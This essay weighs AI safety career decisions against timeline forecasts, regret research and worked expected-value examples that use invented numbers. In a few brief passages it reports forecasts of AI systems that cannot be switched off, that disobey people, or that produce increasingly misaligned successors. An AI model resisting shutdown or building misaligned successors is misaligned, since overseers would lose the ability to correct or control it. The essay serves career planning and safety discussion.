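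Timeline forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) built their scenario around 2027, their most likely year, although their median dates were later. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to 75%. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group thinks a later METR report puts AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the original scenario. Someone who changed career plans to match the group's forecasts would have had four different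 plans in less than twenty months.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters had predicted much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. Things the leaders expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. This is a reason to take forecasts of shorter timelines seriously, though a record over 18 months is weak evidence about the accuracy of predictions for the 2030s.

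### When the window closes

A person can't tell from any of these dates when their work will stop mattering. TheZvi distinguishes between the arrival of a particular AI system, its effects on the physical world, and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The point of no return matters most for W.

How long someone can do useful work differs from person to person. Employees of an AI company may be able to influence the company only until AI can do their jobs. But if the world avoids a catastrophe, people will still have to decide how to use AI and who controls it, so others may have important work to do long after AGI.

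*Timelines to what?* recommends forecasting when the most important decisions about AI will be made. It cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecasts imply roughly a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. But he places only about 15% of the importance of all AI decisions before 2029, with 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. So someone can expect advanced AI soon and still think most of the important decisions will come later.

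The window also depends on what people do. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a successful campaign for a slowdown would give everyone else more time. A simple count of working hours leaves out this benefit of early political work.

### When AI can do safety research

Todd estimates that once AI can do AI research, each company could run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers. Some of them could work on safety. 80,000 Hours' *It's Crunch Time* (2026), an interview with METR's Ajeya Cotra, discusses using advanced AI for safety work while it rapidly speeds up research.

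If AI systems do much of the safety research before the important decisions are made, the value of human work done now will change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,330 people each spend next year on safety research and AI systems then do the equivalent of another 100,000 worker-years. If the value of research grows with the logarithm of total worker-years, one more person's year of the same research adds about 1/76 of what it would have added without the AI systems. But someone who makes the AI systems' research 1% more useful adds the equivalent of 1,000 worker-years.

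This favours work that has to be in place before the AI systems arrive, such as ways to check their results and agreements that companies will use them for safety. It counts against experiments that AI could soon run in an afternoon, unless somebody needs the results now. The calculation also assumes that people can trust the AI systems. TheZvi expects that AI systems doing research would probably produce increasingly misaligned successors. If so, human checking would become more valuable.

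Money may become more useful too. Forethought points out that an organisation could hire as many AI workers as it can afford, all equally skilled, without months of recruitment. Someone who keeps a well-paid job and saves could pay for far more research then than now, if the period lasts long enough to spend the money.

### The case for giving 2027 to AI safety

Rodriguez asks readers to switch to AI safety for 2027 because, she says, AI companies are close to handing AI development over to their own models, with only a few people still involved. She cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier in 2026 thought superintelligence was most of a decade away but has since suggested that AI might match the best human researchers within a couple of months. She writes that if AI research speeds up in this way, the point of no return could come within 12 to 18 months. By then companies could have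 models that are smarter than people in every way, don't do what people want, and can't be switched off.

She also thinks extra work is unusually likely to succeed now, because powerful people are listening and most Americans think AI is moving too fast. California requires the largest AI companies to report how they manage some of the worst risks, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting in independent evaluators, and members of Congress have proposed slowing frontier AI.

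Rodriguez reports that Claire Zabel favours work with quick results. Zabel advises most people to influence AI companies from inside or outside, work on policy that can move very fast, or do safety research that will soon be useful. Examples include testing models at METR, campaigning for state laws with the group Encode, and working with the Midas Project, a watchdog group, to tell the public what companies are doing.

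Rodriguez acknowledges that predictions are hard and that there may be more time than she fears. She also grants that some readers' fear of rejection is justified, because employers want people who already understand the field and need little supervision. Her colleagues who advise career-changers say that many people drop out when they see how much work it takes. She still asks readers to try, and says that even those who don't get a job will know they gave it their best shot.

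That may be a comfort, but it doesn't replace lost savings. The article also sends readers to 80,000 Hours' own AI adviser. Readers can allow for this interest, and for the funding from Zabel's employer, by checking the forecasts and arithmetic themselves.

The weakest step in the argument is from expecting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 to expecting a point of no return that same year. TheZvi considers the researcher fairly likely, but calls a point of no return in 2027 a realistic possibility but unlikely. 80,000 Hours' own strategy page still gives AGI a higher probability of arriving in 2030–2035 than before 2030, though the page may have been last revised before METR's report. But Rodriguez's advice could be right even if 2027 isn't the most likely year. A 20% or 30% chance could justify it if a year of work in a short window does enough good.

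### What a month's delay costs

In the calculation mentioned at the start, Zabel assumes that a newcomer needs three months to switch. A window of W months therefore leaves them W − 3 useful months, and delaying by a month loses 1/(W − 3) of that time.

| Length of the window | Useful time | Share lost by a month's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 33% |
| 1 year | 9 months | 11% |
| 5 years | 57 months | 1.8% |
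| 20 years | 237 months | 0.4% |

Waiting loses one month in every row, but that month is a larger share of the useful time when the window is short. If switching takes nine months, the top of Kairos's range for its most promising participants, someone with a one-year window has three useful months and loses a third of them by waiting one. That makes the delay sound more alarming, even though the person has less to contribute.

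Someone who doesn't know how long the window is should compare a month's delay with the average useful time. Suppose windows of 1, 5 and 20 years have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 (invented figures). The average is about 97 useful months, so a month's delay loses about 1% of the useful time. Even if each month of work in the one-year window does ten times as much good as a month in the others, the delay loses only about 3% of the expected good.

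Spending a month comparing two job offers is worthwhile if it makes the person's later work at least about 1% more useful. If the window were exactly one year, the gain would have to be 12.5%.

Long delays are much harder to justify. With the same three windows, a two-year delay removes about 20% of the average useful time and leaves none in the one-year window. Rodriguez mentions Calum Best, who moved from global health to AI safety after being stuck for two years because the decision seemed so big. He advises making the decision smaller. An evening of reading or a single application takes a few hours and doesn't commit anyone to a new career.

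### Why a graduate and a senior official should plan for different dates

Todd described three scenarios in the May interview. In the first, the companies are right, AI can do AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows by about 2030, perhaps as early as 2028. In the second, bottlenecks and slower growth in computing power delay AI that can do AI research until the early 2030s. In the third, current methods stop producing improvements or become too expensive, and progress stalls, possibly for several decades.

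The longer the wait, the more a person gains from building career capital and trying different options. Some people plan only for the first scenario, because the world would be least prepared for it and each person's work might count most. Todd objects that a new student may not have graduated by then. Someone who has spent ten years rising through government might help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate, so it could make sense for the student to prepare for the second scenario, even at the risk of being too late.

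A rough calculation with the same three windows shows how much depends on the chance of success. Suppose a graduate does nothing useful for ten years, then has either 10 times their starting influence or, if the career goes badly, no more than they started with. By then only the twenty-year window is still open, with ten years left. This plan does more good on average than starting useful work at once if the graduate has at least a 20% chance of reaching the influential post. If the post brings 100 times the influence, a chance of about 2% is enough. In practice a junior official does some good on the way up, so the required chances would be lower.

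An official who already has the post, by contrast, might gain only a few per cent more influence from another year of preparation, and that preparation would be useless if the window closed first. Todd thinks established people can concentrate on the short scenario, while most younger people should plan for a slightly later date.

He pictures a person's ability to help rising over time while the value of each contribution falls, and says the best year is when the two curves cross. But impact is the product of the two, so it peaks when the percentage growth in ability slows to the percentage fall in value. If a graduate's influence grows by 25% a year while the value of a given amount of influence falls by 10%, waiting increases their impact, but it would reduce their impact if that growth slowed to 5%.

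How much timelines should change the commitment depends on the kind of work as well as the person. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, thinks that policy work inside AI companies can matter on very short timelines and American government policy on almost all of them, while policy in China and in middle powers matters more on longer ones. Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, argues that nobody has enough evidence to determine the date, and that this uncertainty matters even more for the field than for one person. The field can have different people prepare for different dates.

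### Ord's account of when work is most useful

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord identified one reason to do this work late and four to do it early. The reason to wait is that distant dangers are hard to foresee. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may find that the danger comes from another kind, or that others would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

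Work that changes the field's direction is better done early, because a wrong course wastes more work the longer people follow it. Education and training are also worth more early, since there are more years in which to use the skills. Recruitment is better done early too. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later, although growing too fast might dilute the movement's values or make it collapse. Finally, some research has to happen in stages, so adding people at the end doesn't help much. Ord was least certain about this last reason, since the business examples he knew suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

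When Ord wrote, the median estimate among 174 surveyed experts was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. With about 25 years left, he recommended doing strategy, training and recruitment first and most of the direct research later. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a danger is real or earns the subject academic respect.

On a short timeline, we are already in the "later" period. If there is only a year left, a hundred hours of work from new recruits will mostly come too late, and researchers can study systems quite similar to the dangerous ones. This supports Zabel's preference for quick results. In Todd's third scenario, we would still be in the position Ord describes, and someone who spent 2027 studying current models might have done better to train or to recruit others.

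### Training first or starting now

The same three windows can help someone decide whether to build career capital first. Suppose they can either start useful work now or spend a year training, which raises their output by half from then on. The numbers are invented, and one unit is a year of untrained work.

| Window | Probability | Start now | Train for a year first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
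| 5 years | 0.4 | 5 | 4 × 1.5 = 6 |
| 20 years | 0.3 | 20 | 19 × 1.5 = 28.5 |
| Expected value | | 8.3 | 10.95 |

Training first comes out 2.65 units ahead of starting now, and nearly all of that difference comes from the twenty-year window. Starting now is better only if a year of work in the one-year window is worth at least 9.8 times as much as a year in the other windows.

The result also depends on how much the training helps. At equal weights, training is worthwhile if it raises output by more than about 14%. A graduate might easily gain that much from a good year, but a senior official might not.

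The comparison assumes that people learn only while they are training. If someone who starts work now becomes 50% more productive after three years in the job, starting now yields 11.25 units, more than training first. If that improvement takes four years, training first yields very slightly more. An apprenticeship with an experienced researcher may therefore be better than a course, even if the apprentice learns much more slowly.

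Someone could also do both, working half-time and training half-time for two years and then working full-time at the higher level. This produces 10.75 units, almost as much as training first, and it still produces something if the window closes after a year. This mixed plan is the best of the three if a year in the one-year window counts for between about 2 and 17 times as much as a year in the other windows. If a half-time worker produces only 37.5% as much as a full-time one, because keeping up with the field takes time, the range narrows to between about 5 and 13. This is one of the clearest arguments for part-time work, though only as a step towards a full-time job.

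### Does a short window deserve ten times the weight?

People usually give extra weight to AI arriving soon because few people would then be working on the problem, and they would know which companies and methods to focus on. *Timelines to what?* weights the years before 2029 by a factor of 3 and the years after 2036 by a third. These figures come from a 2024 survey about a slightly different question and, according to the essay, may be totally wrong.

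Applying these factors to Greenblatt's estimates raises the share of importance before 2029 from 15% to 44%. This reverses the essay's advice on a two-year master's degree that makes someone 40% more effective until 2036. The degree comes out slightly ahead without the factors, 63 to 60, because most of the important decisions come after graduation, but it falls behind by about 61 to 87 once they are included. Any factor above 1.2 for the years before 2029 would reverse the result in this case, because the degree takes two years and its benefits last only eight.

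The training example is less sensitive to the weights. If we give the one-year window a weight of 3 and the twenty-year window a weight of one third, training first still yields slightly more than starting now (5.25 units compared with 4.9).

Forethought doubts that short timelines deserve much extra weight. In a rough research note from January 2026, it estimated that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research is automated around 2035 than if it is automated by the end of 2027. One reason is that a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. On that estimate, a year of work under the 2027 timeline would have to reduce takeover risk by 13 to 15 times as much as a year under the 2035 timeline to be ten times as valuable.

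Forethought nevertheless thinks that people who can already do good research or policy work should probably focus on shorter timelines, and donors on somewhat longer ones. A newcomer who would spend a quarter of the year learning the field is somewhere in between. They might achieve very little in a one-year window, however neglected the problem is.

A factor of ten therefore seems hard to defend. But the factor has to be that high partly because the example counts a year of work in the 2040s as equal to a year now. If the field kept growing by 21% a year, it would be 45 times as large after twenty years, and on the logarithmic model one more worker would add only 1/45 as much as now. If we reduce the value of each later year to match the field's growth, starting now yields 3.4 units and training first yields 3.6. The one-year window then needs a weight of only 1.7 for starting now to be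 the better choice.

Ord's point about distant dangers favors waiting instead, since people who wait can aim their work better. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Starting now and training for a year first are about equally reasonable for someone who expects a 50% gain from the training, but someone who expects a 10% gain should start now.

### Two intense years or a steady half week

We can use the same windows to compare two ways of limiting a commitment. One person works 60 hours a week for two years, producing 1.25 units a year, then returns to their old career. Another works half-time until the window closes, producing 0.5 units a year.

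| Plan | 1-year window | 5-year window | 20-year window | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two intense years, then stop | 1.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Half-time throughout | 0.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Two intense years, then half-time | 1.25 | 4 | 11.5 | 5.4 |
| Full-time throughout | 1 | 5 | 20 | 8.3 |

The two intense years do much better than the steady half week in the one-year window and much worse in the twenty-year one. They come out ahead overall only if a year in the one-year window counts for more than ten times as much as a year in the others, which is hard to defend. The half-time result slightly overstates what a newcomer would contribute, because someone learning the field half-time takes longer to become useful.

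Someone willing to work either intensely or half-time should consider doing the intense work first and then going half-time. Two intense years followed by half-time work beat half-time work throughout in all three windows, by 15% in one and by a wide margin in the other two. The plan fails if the intense period leaves the person too exhausted to continue, or if no employer will take them on half-time afterwards. The exit-rate model measures the first of these risks.

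Uncertainty about the date also changes when to work hardest. With a known five-year window, it made sense to save the long hours for the end, when burnout would waste the least time. With these three windows, the first year of work is certain to fall inside the window, each of the next four has a 70% chance, and each later year has a 30% chance. A year of full-time work is therefore worth more than three times as much now as in ten years, provided the person would do it equally well at either time.

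This strengthens the case for taking a sabbatical in 2027, even among people who expect AGI in the 2030s, but not the case for spending all their savings or ruling out a return to their old career.

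## How do regret and the chance to learn bear on the choice?

Someone who distrusts the guessed probabilities behind an expected value may prefer to ask which choice they would regret least. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule for this, called minimax regret, that uses no probabilities.

In Savage's rule, regret is the difference between what a person gets and the most they could have got if they had known how things would turn out. The person works out the largest regret that each option could bring, then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

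Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full-time commitment to AI safety is worth +10 if the work pays off and −6 if it doesn't, because of lost income and damage to the old career. Doing nothing is worth 0, and giving a share x of one's working time brings x times the full-time result. If the work pays off, someone who gave x has missed out on 10 − 10x. If it doesn't, they have lost 6x.

| Share of working time | Regret if the work pays off | Regret if it doesn't | Largest regret |
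|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 62.5% | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The maximum regret is lowest where the two columns are equal. Solving 10 − 10x = 6x gives x = 10/16, or 62.5%, which is 25 hours of a 40-hour week.

A person who maximizes expected value would never prefer such a compromise. If the work succeeds with probability p, giving it a share x of their time has an expected value of x(16p − 6). This is positive when p is above 0.375, so they would give all their time, and negative below that, so they would give none. At exactly 0.375, every share has the same expected value.

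### Why the rule is hard to defend

Minimax regret gives the same answer, 25 hours a week, whether the chance of success is 1% or 99%. At 90%, full commitment has an expected value of 8.4, and working 25 hours gives up more than a third of it. At 10%, working 25 hours has an expected value of −2.75, which is worse than the 0 from staying at home. Most people know enough about their own prospects to tell these two cases apart.

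The rule's recommendation can also change when someone adds an option that hardly anyone would choose. Suppose the person could also remortgage their house and work to exhaustion, which is worth +14 if the work succeeds and −100 if it doesn't. On expected value, this beats an ordinary full-time commitment only for someone more than 96% sure of success. Minimax regret doesn't favour it either. But adding it raises the best possible result from 10 to 14, so anyone who does less has more to regret if the work succeeds. The recommended share rises from 62.5% to 87.5%, although the person's job, skills and chances haven't changed.

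*Decision rules when the agent is ignorant of all probabilities*, a set of study notes, lists this among the conditions that the mathematician John Milnor suggested for rules of this kind. Another condition is that someone who finds two options equally good should be just as happy to pick between them at random. Minimax regret violates this condition too. In the table's example, working 40% of the time and working full-time both have a largest regret of 6. Tossing a coin between them averages out to a 70% share, which has a largest regret of 4.2, so the rule ranks the coin toss above either plan.

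A milder version of the rule makes better use of what the person knows. Suppose they can't name a single probability but are confident that it lies between 0.3 and 0.45. Full-time work has an expected value of 1.2 at 0.45 and −1.2 at 0.3. Minimising the largest regret over this range gives a share of 50%, and the person loses at most 0.6 compared with the better of full-time work and none. If the whole range lay above 0.375, full-time work would minimise the largest regret. So the rule supports a half-time commitment only for someone who can't tell whether the probability is above or below 0.375, and for that person the choice doesn't matter very much.

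Half-time work also has to be productive. If keeping up with the field takes eight hours a week, as in an earlier example, the original rule gives 28 hours instead of 25.

### What people actually regret

People's regret doesn't follow Savage's arithmetic. In early experiments, people expected an investor who lost money by switching shares to feel worse than one who lost the same amount by keeping them. Yet when people look back on their lives, they often regret things they never did. To explain this, Gilovich and Medvec (1994) proposed in *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret* that mistaken actions hurt more than failures to act at first, but less in the long run.

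They first telephoned 60 adults in Syracuse, New York. 75% regretted things they hadn't done more than things they had done. They then collected 213 regrets from 77 people, including retired professors, nursing-home residents, students and university staff. After they excluded ten regrets about events beyond anyone's control, 63% of the rest were about failures to act.

In another study, students read about two men at the same university who were thinking of transferring. One left and one stayed, and both came to wish they had done the opposite. About three quarters of the students thought the man who left would feel worse at first, but 64% thought the man who stayed would feel worse in the long run. Finally, 32 people compared their most regretted action with their most regretted inaction. They were almost evenly split over which they regretted more from the past week, but 84% regretted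 the inaction more when they considered their whole lives.

That 84% has not held up well. Yeung and Feldman repeated four of the five studies in 2022 with 988 American participants recruited online, according to Silicon Canals. The three that asked about general or imagined regrets showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The fourth, which compared people's own recent and lifelong regrets, did not show it. FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret* records the result as mixed.

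Richardson and Gilovich (2023), in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, repeated that last study with 2,600 visitors to a science museum in Chicago. 58% of visitors regretted an action more than an inaction when they thought about the past few days, and 51% did when they thought about their whole lives. The difference was real but small, and there was no majority for inaction in the long run. Richardson and Gilovich suspect that many of the visitors were children, who haven't had time to build up lifelong regrets. That is plausible, though they didn't record ages.

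For *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets* (2016), Towers, Williams and colleagues asked an older sample about their greatest regret in life. The regrets were about 22 years old on average, and 54% of people named a failure to act. In a 2025 study of computer science students, *Investigating the content and correlates of undergraduate students' academic regrets*, regrets about things left undone were slightly less intense than regrets about things done.

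Together, these studies support the claim that regret over an action tends to fade relative to regret over an inaction, but it is doubtful whether most people end up regretting inaction more.

Gilovich and Medvec's explanations for the pattern also imply that long-term regret is a poor guide to what someone should have done. People repair their mistaken actions, for example by leaving a bad job, and find some good in the results. An opportunity they passed up has no actual results, so they can imagine any number of good ones. They also forget how hard it would have been. Cornell alumni who had graduated three and a half years earlier thought an extra course would have cut into their sleep and social life less than current students thought it would. So someone who turned down an AI safety job in 2027 may be sure by 2035 that they would have done well in it, whether or not that is true.

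The psychologist Daniel Kahneman doubted that old regrets over inaction hurt very much, and thought they were mostly wistful. He then studied the question with the two original researchers, Gilovich and Medvec. In their paper *Varieties of regret*, regrets about actions mainly brought up "hot" emotions such as anger.

*What You See Is What You Regret* reports experiments in which drawing people's attention to some of the options they had passed over made them regret their choice more. A person who reads appeals to join AI safety every week may therefore feel worse about staying out than someone in the same position who doesn't.

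### Levitt's coin toss

Surveys of regret can't show whether people would have been happier if they had chosen differently. To test this, the economist Steven Levitt set up a website that offered to toss a coin for people struggling with a decision (*Heads or Tails*, 2016). Over about a year, the site recorded 22,511 usable tosses, 2,186 of them about quitting a job. Levitt surveyed people again after two and six months, asking them to rate their happiness from 1 to 10.

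For important decisions, such as leaving a job or a partner, about 56% of those who replied had followed the coin toss, compared with the 50% expected by chance. People whose toss came up for a change were therefore about 12 percentage points more likely to make one than people whose toss came up against it.

People who made an important change were about one point happier than those who didn't, but they may have differed in other ways from the start. Levitt avoided this problem by comparing people according to their coin toss, which was random, rather than by whether they changed. He took the difference in average happiness between everyone whose toss came up for change and everyone whose toss came up for staying put, and divided it by the difference in the share who changed, which was 0.12. If the first group were 0.24 points happier (an invented figure), the estimated gain from changing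 would be 0.24 ÷ 0.12, or 2 points, for people who changed because of the toss.

By this method, important changes had no clear effect on happiness after two months but raised it by about one standard deviation after six. Quitting a job also had a large positive effect at six months, although the estimates for individual questions were imprecise. Minor changes, such as going on a diet, made no lasting difference. The later version, Levitt (2021), adds that people told to make an important change were more satisfied with their decisions.

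This is better evidence than the regret surveys, because it compares similar people who made different choices. It suggests that people who are truly undecided about leaving a job may be too cautious. But it has several limits:

- The participants were mostly young, male and highly educated, and came to the site through Levitt's popular work.
- Levitt received 8,159 completed surveys after six months, down from 13,935 after two. Dividing by 0.12 multiplies any bias in who replied by about eight.
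- The result applies only to people so undecided that a coin could sway them.
- Six months is too short to show what quitting does to a career.

Someone who leaves a job they dislike has an obvious reason to be happier six months later, but that reason doesn't apply to someone who leaves a job they love for AI safety because they are frightened. Levitt also measured how happy people were after making a change, not how much good they did for others.

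### "I could not live with myself if I had not tried"

Rodriguez says she would like to spend 2027 in a normal job with normal hours, perhaps thinking about a second child. She won't, because "I don't think I could live with myself" if it turned out to be the last year and she hadn't given it everything.

As a statement about herself, this is a good reason. If staying out would make someone miserable, that misery should be weighed along with lost income and missed dinners. In the example above, suppose a person who does nothing would suffer a regret of −4 if the work would have succeeded. The chance of success at which they should commit falls from 37.5% to 30%. If they would also suffer a regret of −2 after a failed attempt, it rises again to about 36%. Counting both regrets may therefore change the decision little.

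The argument is weaker as advice to other people. The research gives only modest support for expecting them to regret inaction more, and it concerns regrets that developed over years. If the worst happens within 12 to 18 months, there may be nobody left to feel regret. If the danger passes, someone who stayed in their old job may feel relieved. The regret that Rodriguez fears makes most sense if humanity survives but things go badly.

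Spending too little time with family and friends is also a kind of inaction that people regret. Among Gilovich and Medvec's 213 regrets, 15 were about too little time with friends and relatives, while only 7 were about missed career opportunities or too little effort at work. A parent who works 60 hours a week through 2027 may avoid a lasting regret about not switching careers but end up with one about time missed with family. Another 17 of the 213 regrets were about rushing into something too soon.

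It is also unclear how much someone has to do to count as having "tried". A year of full-time work would convince almost anyone that they had, but for many people a serious three-month attempt or ten good hours a week might be enough. Wanting to avoid regret is a reason to do enough to respect their own decision, which may be much less than the amount that does the most good.

### The wish to make a difference oneself

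Many people dread spending years on AI safety and achieving nothing. A career in teaching or medicine almost certainly helps somebody, while one person's safety research will probably not prevent a catastrophe. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues argue in *On the desire to make a difference* (2022) that this worry can lead people to choose options that are worse for the world.

They distinguish between wanting the world to go well and wanting to be the one who improves it. In one of their examples, a man has $1,000 to give to two health charities. He thinks that each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run, and that one is slightly better on average. Splitting the money lowers the chance that his gift achieves nothing from 50% to perhaps 25%, but it also lowers the good he can expect to do.

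A teacher considering AI safety work faces a similar choice. Suppose a year of teaching is certain to do 1 unit of good, and a year of AI safety work does 2 on average, but only because it has a chance of doing much more. Suppose the teacher also values each result by the square root of the good they personally do, a common way to model a dislike of risk. The next table, which again uses invented numbers, shows how they would divide their time.

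| Chance that the AI safety work makes a difference | Good it does in a year if it succeeds | Share of time for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 67% |
| 10% | 20 | 15% |
| 1% | 200 | 1.5% |

Full-time AI safety work would do the most good on average in every row. Yet as success becomes less likely, the teacher goes from spending most of the week on it to spending about 36 minutes a week. This may be part of the appeal of a small commitment alongside a safer career, which lets someone feel they have taken part in AI safety without risking a wasted year.

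Greaves and colleagues use a coin toss to show why this caution isn't the same as caring about the world. In a version with figures added, the world's value will be 10 after heads and 0 after tails if you do nothing.

| Choice | World after heads | World after tails | Your own difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | None |
| Project A | 20 | 10 | 10 either way |
| Project B | 10 | 22 | 0 or 22 |

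Project A gives the world an equal chance of 10 or 20, and project B an equal chance of 10 or 22. Someone who cares only about how the world turns out should prefer B. But B has a 50% chance of making no difference, so someone who values their own contribution the way the teacher does would choose A.

The problem gets worse when many people think this way. In another example, two people can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed. If both people play safe, they save four lives and do some harm, whereas if both take the risk, they are certain to save four lives and do no harm, though one of them will have achieved nothing. AI safety may contain pairs of projects like this, such as rival methods of which only one can work. The field needs people on both, so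 some will spend years on the method that fails.

People also tend to avoid bets whose odds they don't know, even when the odds could as easily be better as worse. Greaves and colleagues show that this aversion can cause the same trouble when two people bet on opposite results. It matters in AI safety because the probabilities are so uncertain. A well-tested health programme feels safer partly because researchers have measured what it does, but those measurements only reduce the donor's uncertainty about their own gift and leave the uncertainty about AI unchanged.

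The wish to be personally important can mislead people in other ways. One character in the paper jumps into a pond to save a child although a better rescuer is ready, much as a weak candidate might take a post that a stronger one would have filled. Another would prefer a disaster to be severe because he could then save more people. Someone who gave up a career because of AI risk might similarly feel disappointed by good news about that risk.

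Greaves and colleagues accept that people may want a meaningful life as well as a better world, and don't claim that every preference of this kind is wrong. They concede that the argument from group failure isn't conclusive. They criticize people who think they are being purely benevolent but are really protecting themselves from having worked for nothing. Caution about one's own rent, health or children is different, because those losses fall on particular people who can't spread them across the rest of the world.

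### What a trial is worth

A smaller commitment makes much more sense if it teaches the person something. Take the payoffs from the start of this section, +10 if the work succeeds and −6 if it fails, and suppose the chance of success is 40%. Committing fully at once has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 6 = 0.4. Now suppose the person can first run a trial that reveals whether the full commitment would succeed, but reduces the payoff by 1 whatever the result. They then commit only in the 40% of cases where it would succeed, which raises the expected value to 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3.

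Nearly all of the improvement comes from avoiding the failures. With these payoffs, the trial is the best plan when the chance of success is between 10% and about 83%. Below that range it is better not to start, and above it the person would learn too little for the trial to be worthwhile.

No real trial reveals that much. The next table assumes that a trial has the stated accuracy for both good and bad prospects, and that the person acts on the result.

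| Accuracy of the trial | Expected value with the trial | Expected value of committing at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.00 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 2.24 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 1.48 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 60% | −0.04 | 0.40 |

The trial is worth running only if its result is right at least about two thirds of the time. That isn't a high standard for judging whether someone can finish a project or work with a supervisor, but a three-month trial can't show whether the work will help to prevent a catastrophe.

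So the value of a trial depends on what the person is unsure about. Suppose the 40% chance combines a 50% chance that they suit the work with an 80% chance that it pays off if they do. A trial that reveals only whether they suit it raises the expected value to 2.4. If they instead have an 80% chance of suiting the work and a 50% chance that it then pays off, the same trial brings the expected value to only 0.6. A student who has never done research has much to learn from a trial, but an experienced manager who doubts whether any policy work can succeed would learn more from talking to people who have done it.

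Thinking harder about a change is a poor substitute for trying it. Of Levitt's participants who said before the coin toss that they were certain to make a change, only about 80% had made it two months later if the toss came up for the change, and fewer than half if it came up against. People who predict their own actions this badly may not be much better at predicting whether they will enjoy a new career.

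### When half a week gives the wrong answer

A part-time trial requires giving up less than a full-time one, but it can wrongly discourage or encourage people. The software engineer got nowhere in the evenings, but that result depended on tiredness as much as talent. Suppose an evening trial wrongly rejects half of the people who would do well full-time, but wrongly encourages only 10% of those who wouldn't. If running the trial subtracts 1 from the payoff, its expected value is 0.64, barely more than that of committing at once.

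The trial can also be too encouraging. Someone who writes about AI on Saturdays chooses the subject, has no meetings and doesn't need the money. They may dislike the same work when a manager sets the deadlines and their rent depends on it. If the trial encourages half of the people who wouldn't do well and discourages 10% of those who would, its expected value is 0.8.

A full-time trial that is 90% accurate has an expected value of 1.24 even if it costs twice as much. Someone could do eighty hours of work during a two-week holiday, to see whether they can concentrate on the subject all day, or at ten hours a week for eight weeks, to see whether they keep coming back to it when they are busy.

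Anyone who intends to stay part-time should test part-time work, because a successful fortnight of full-time work is weak evidence that they can manage ten hours a week for five years alongside a job and a family.

Trials also use up part of the window. Suppose a trial is 80% accurate and produces nothing useful itself, so that the gain of 10 shrinks in proportion to the time the trial takes. The trial is still better than committing at once if it takes less than about a third of the window. With a one-year window, a three-month trial is short enough, but a six-month trial is too long. A trial that consists of real work for a real organisation loses less time, because its results may be useful even if the person then leaves.

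### Leave, sabbaticals and three-month plans

The best arrangement is often a full-time job with the option of returning to the old one. If the current employer grants a leave of absence, the loss from a failed attempt might be 2 instead of 6. At a 40% chance of success, the expected value of committing at once then rises from 0.4 to 2.8, nearly as much as with the perfect trial. Committing also becomes worthwhile at about a 17% chance of success, rather than 37.5%. Someone choosing between asking for leave and spending three more months of evenings on preparation should probably ask for leave first.

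A sabbatical has similar advantages, but what a person learns from it depends on how they use it. Someone who spends most of it applying for jobs will learn whether employers want them before learning whether they are good at the work. A short contract or a funded project with an experienced supervisor tests their ability more directly.

People who can't get leave can follow a fixed plan alongside their job, such as Matt Beard's three-month transition guide. Three months is long enough to learn the basic arguments, talk to people in the field, finish one small piece of work and send some applications. It is also short enough that most people can go back to their old routine with little lost. The trial should resemble the job. Someone who wants to work in operations will learn more from organising one event for a safety group than from a course on machine learning.

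### Deciding in advance when to stop

A trial is useful only if a bad result would change what the person does, and people find it hard to change course once they have started. *Investigating the conditional effects of action versus inaction decisions on regret* (2026) proposes that when people choose to act for a good reason and then meet a temporary setback, they justify the decision to themselves and come to see it more favourably. This may protect them from regret, but it could also keep them in a failing project.

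Before starting, it therefore helps to write down an end date and what would count as success. For a three-month research trial, the criteria might look like this:

- Continue if the person has finished a piece of work and an experienced researcher, preferably not a friend, thinks it is useful.
- Stop if they have missed most of their own deadlines without an outside cause such as illness.
- Stop early if savings fall below an agreed amount, or if the person's health or family life suffers badly.

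Applications need a separate rule, because so many good candidates fail. Suppose a strong candidate has a 15% chance of success with each application, a weak one has 3%, and someone initially thinks they are equally likely to be either. After two rejections, the chance that they are a strong candidate has fallen only from 50% to 43%. After ten, it is about 21%. These figures treat each decision as independent, so they exaggerate what ten rejections from similar programmes would show. Even so, it makes little sense to give up after two rejections or to ignore fifteen.

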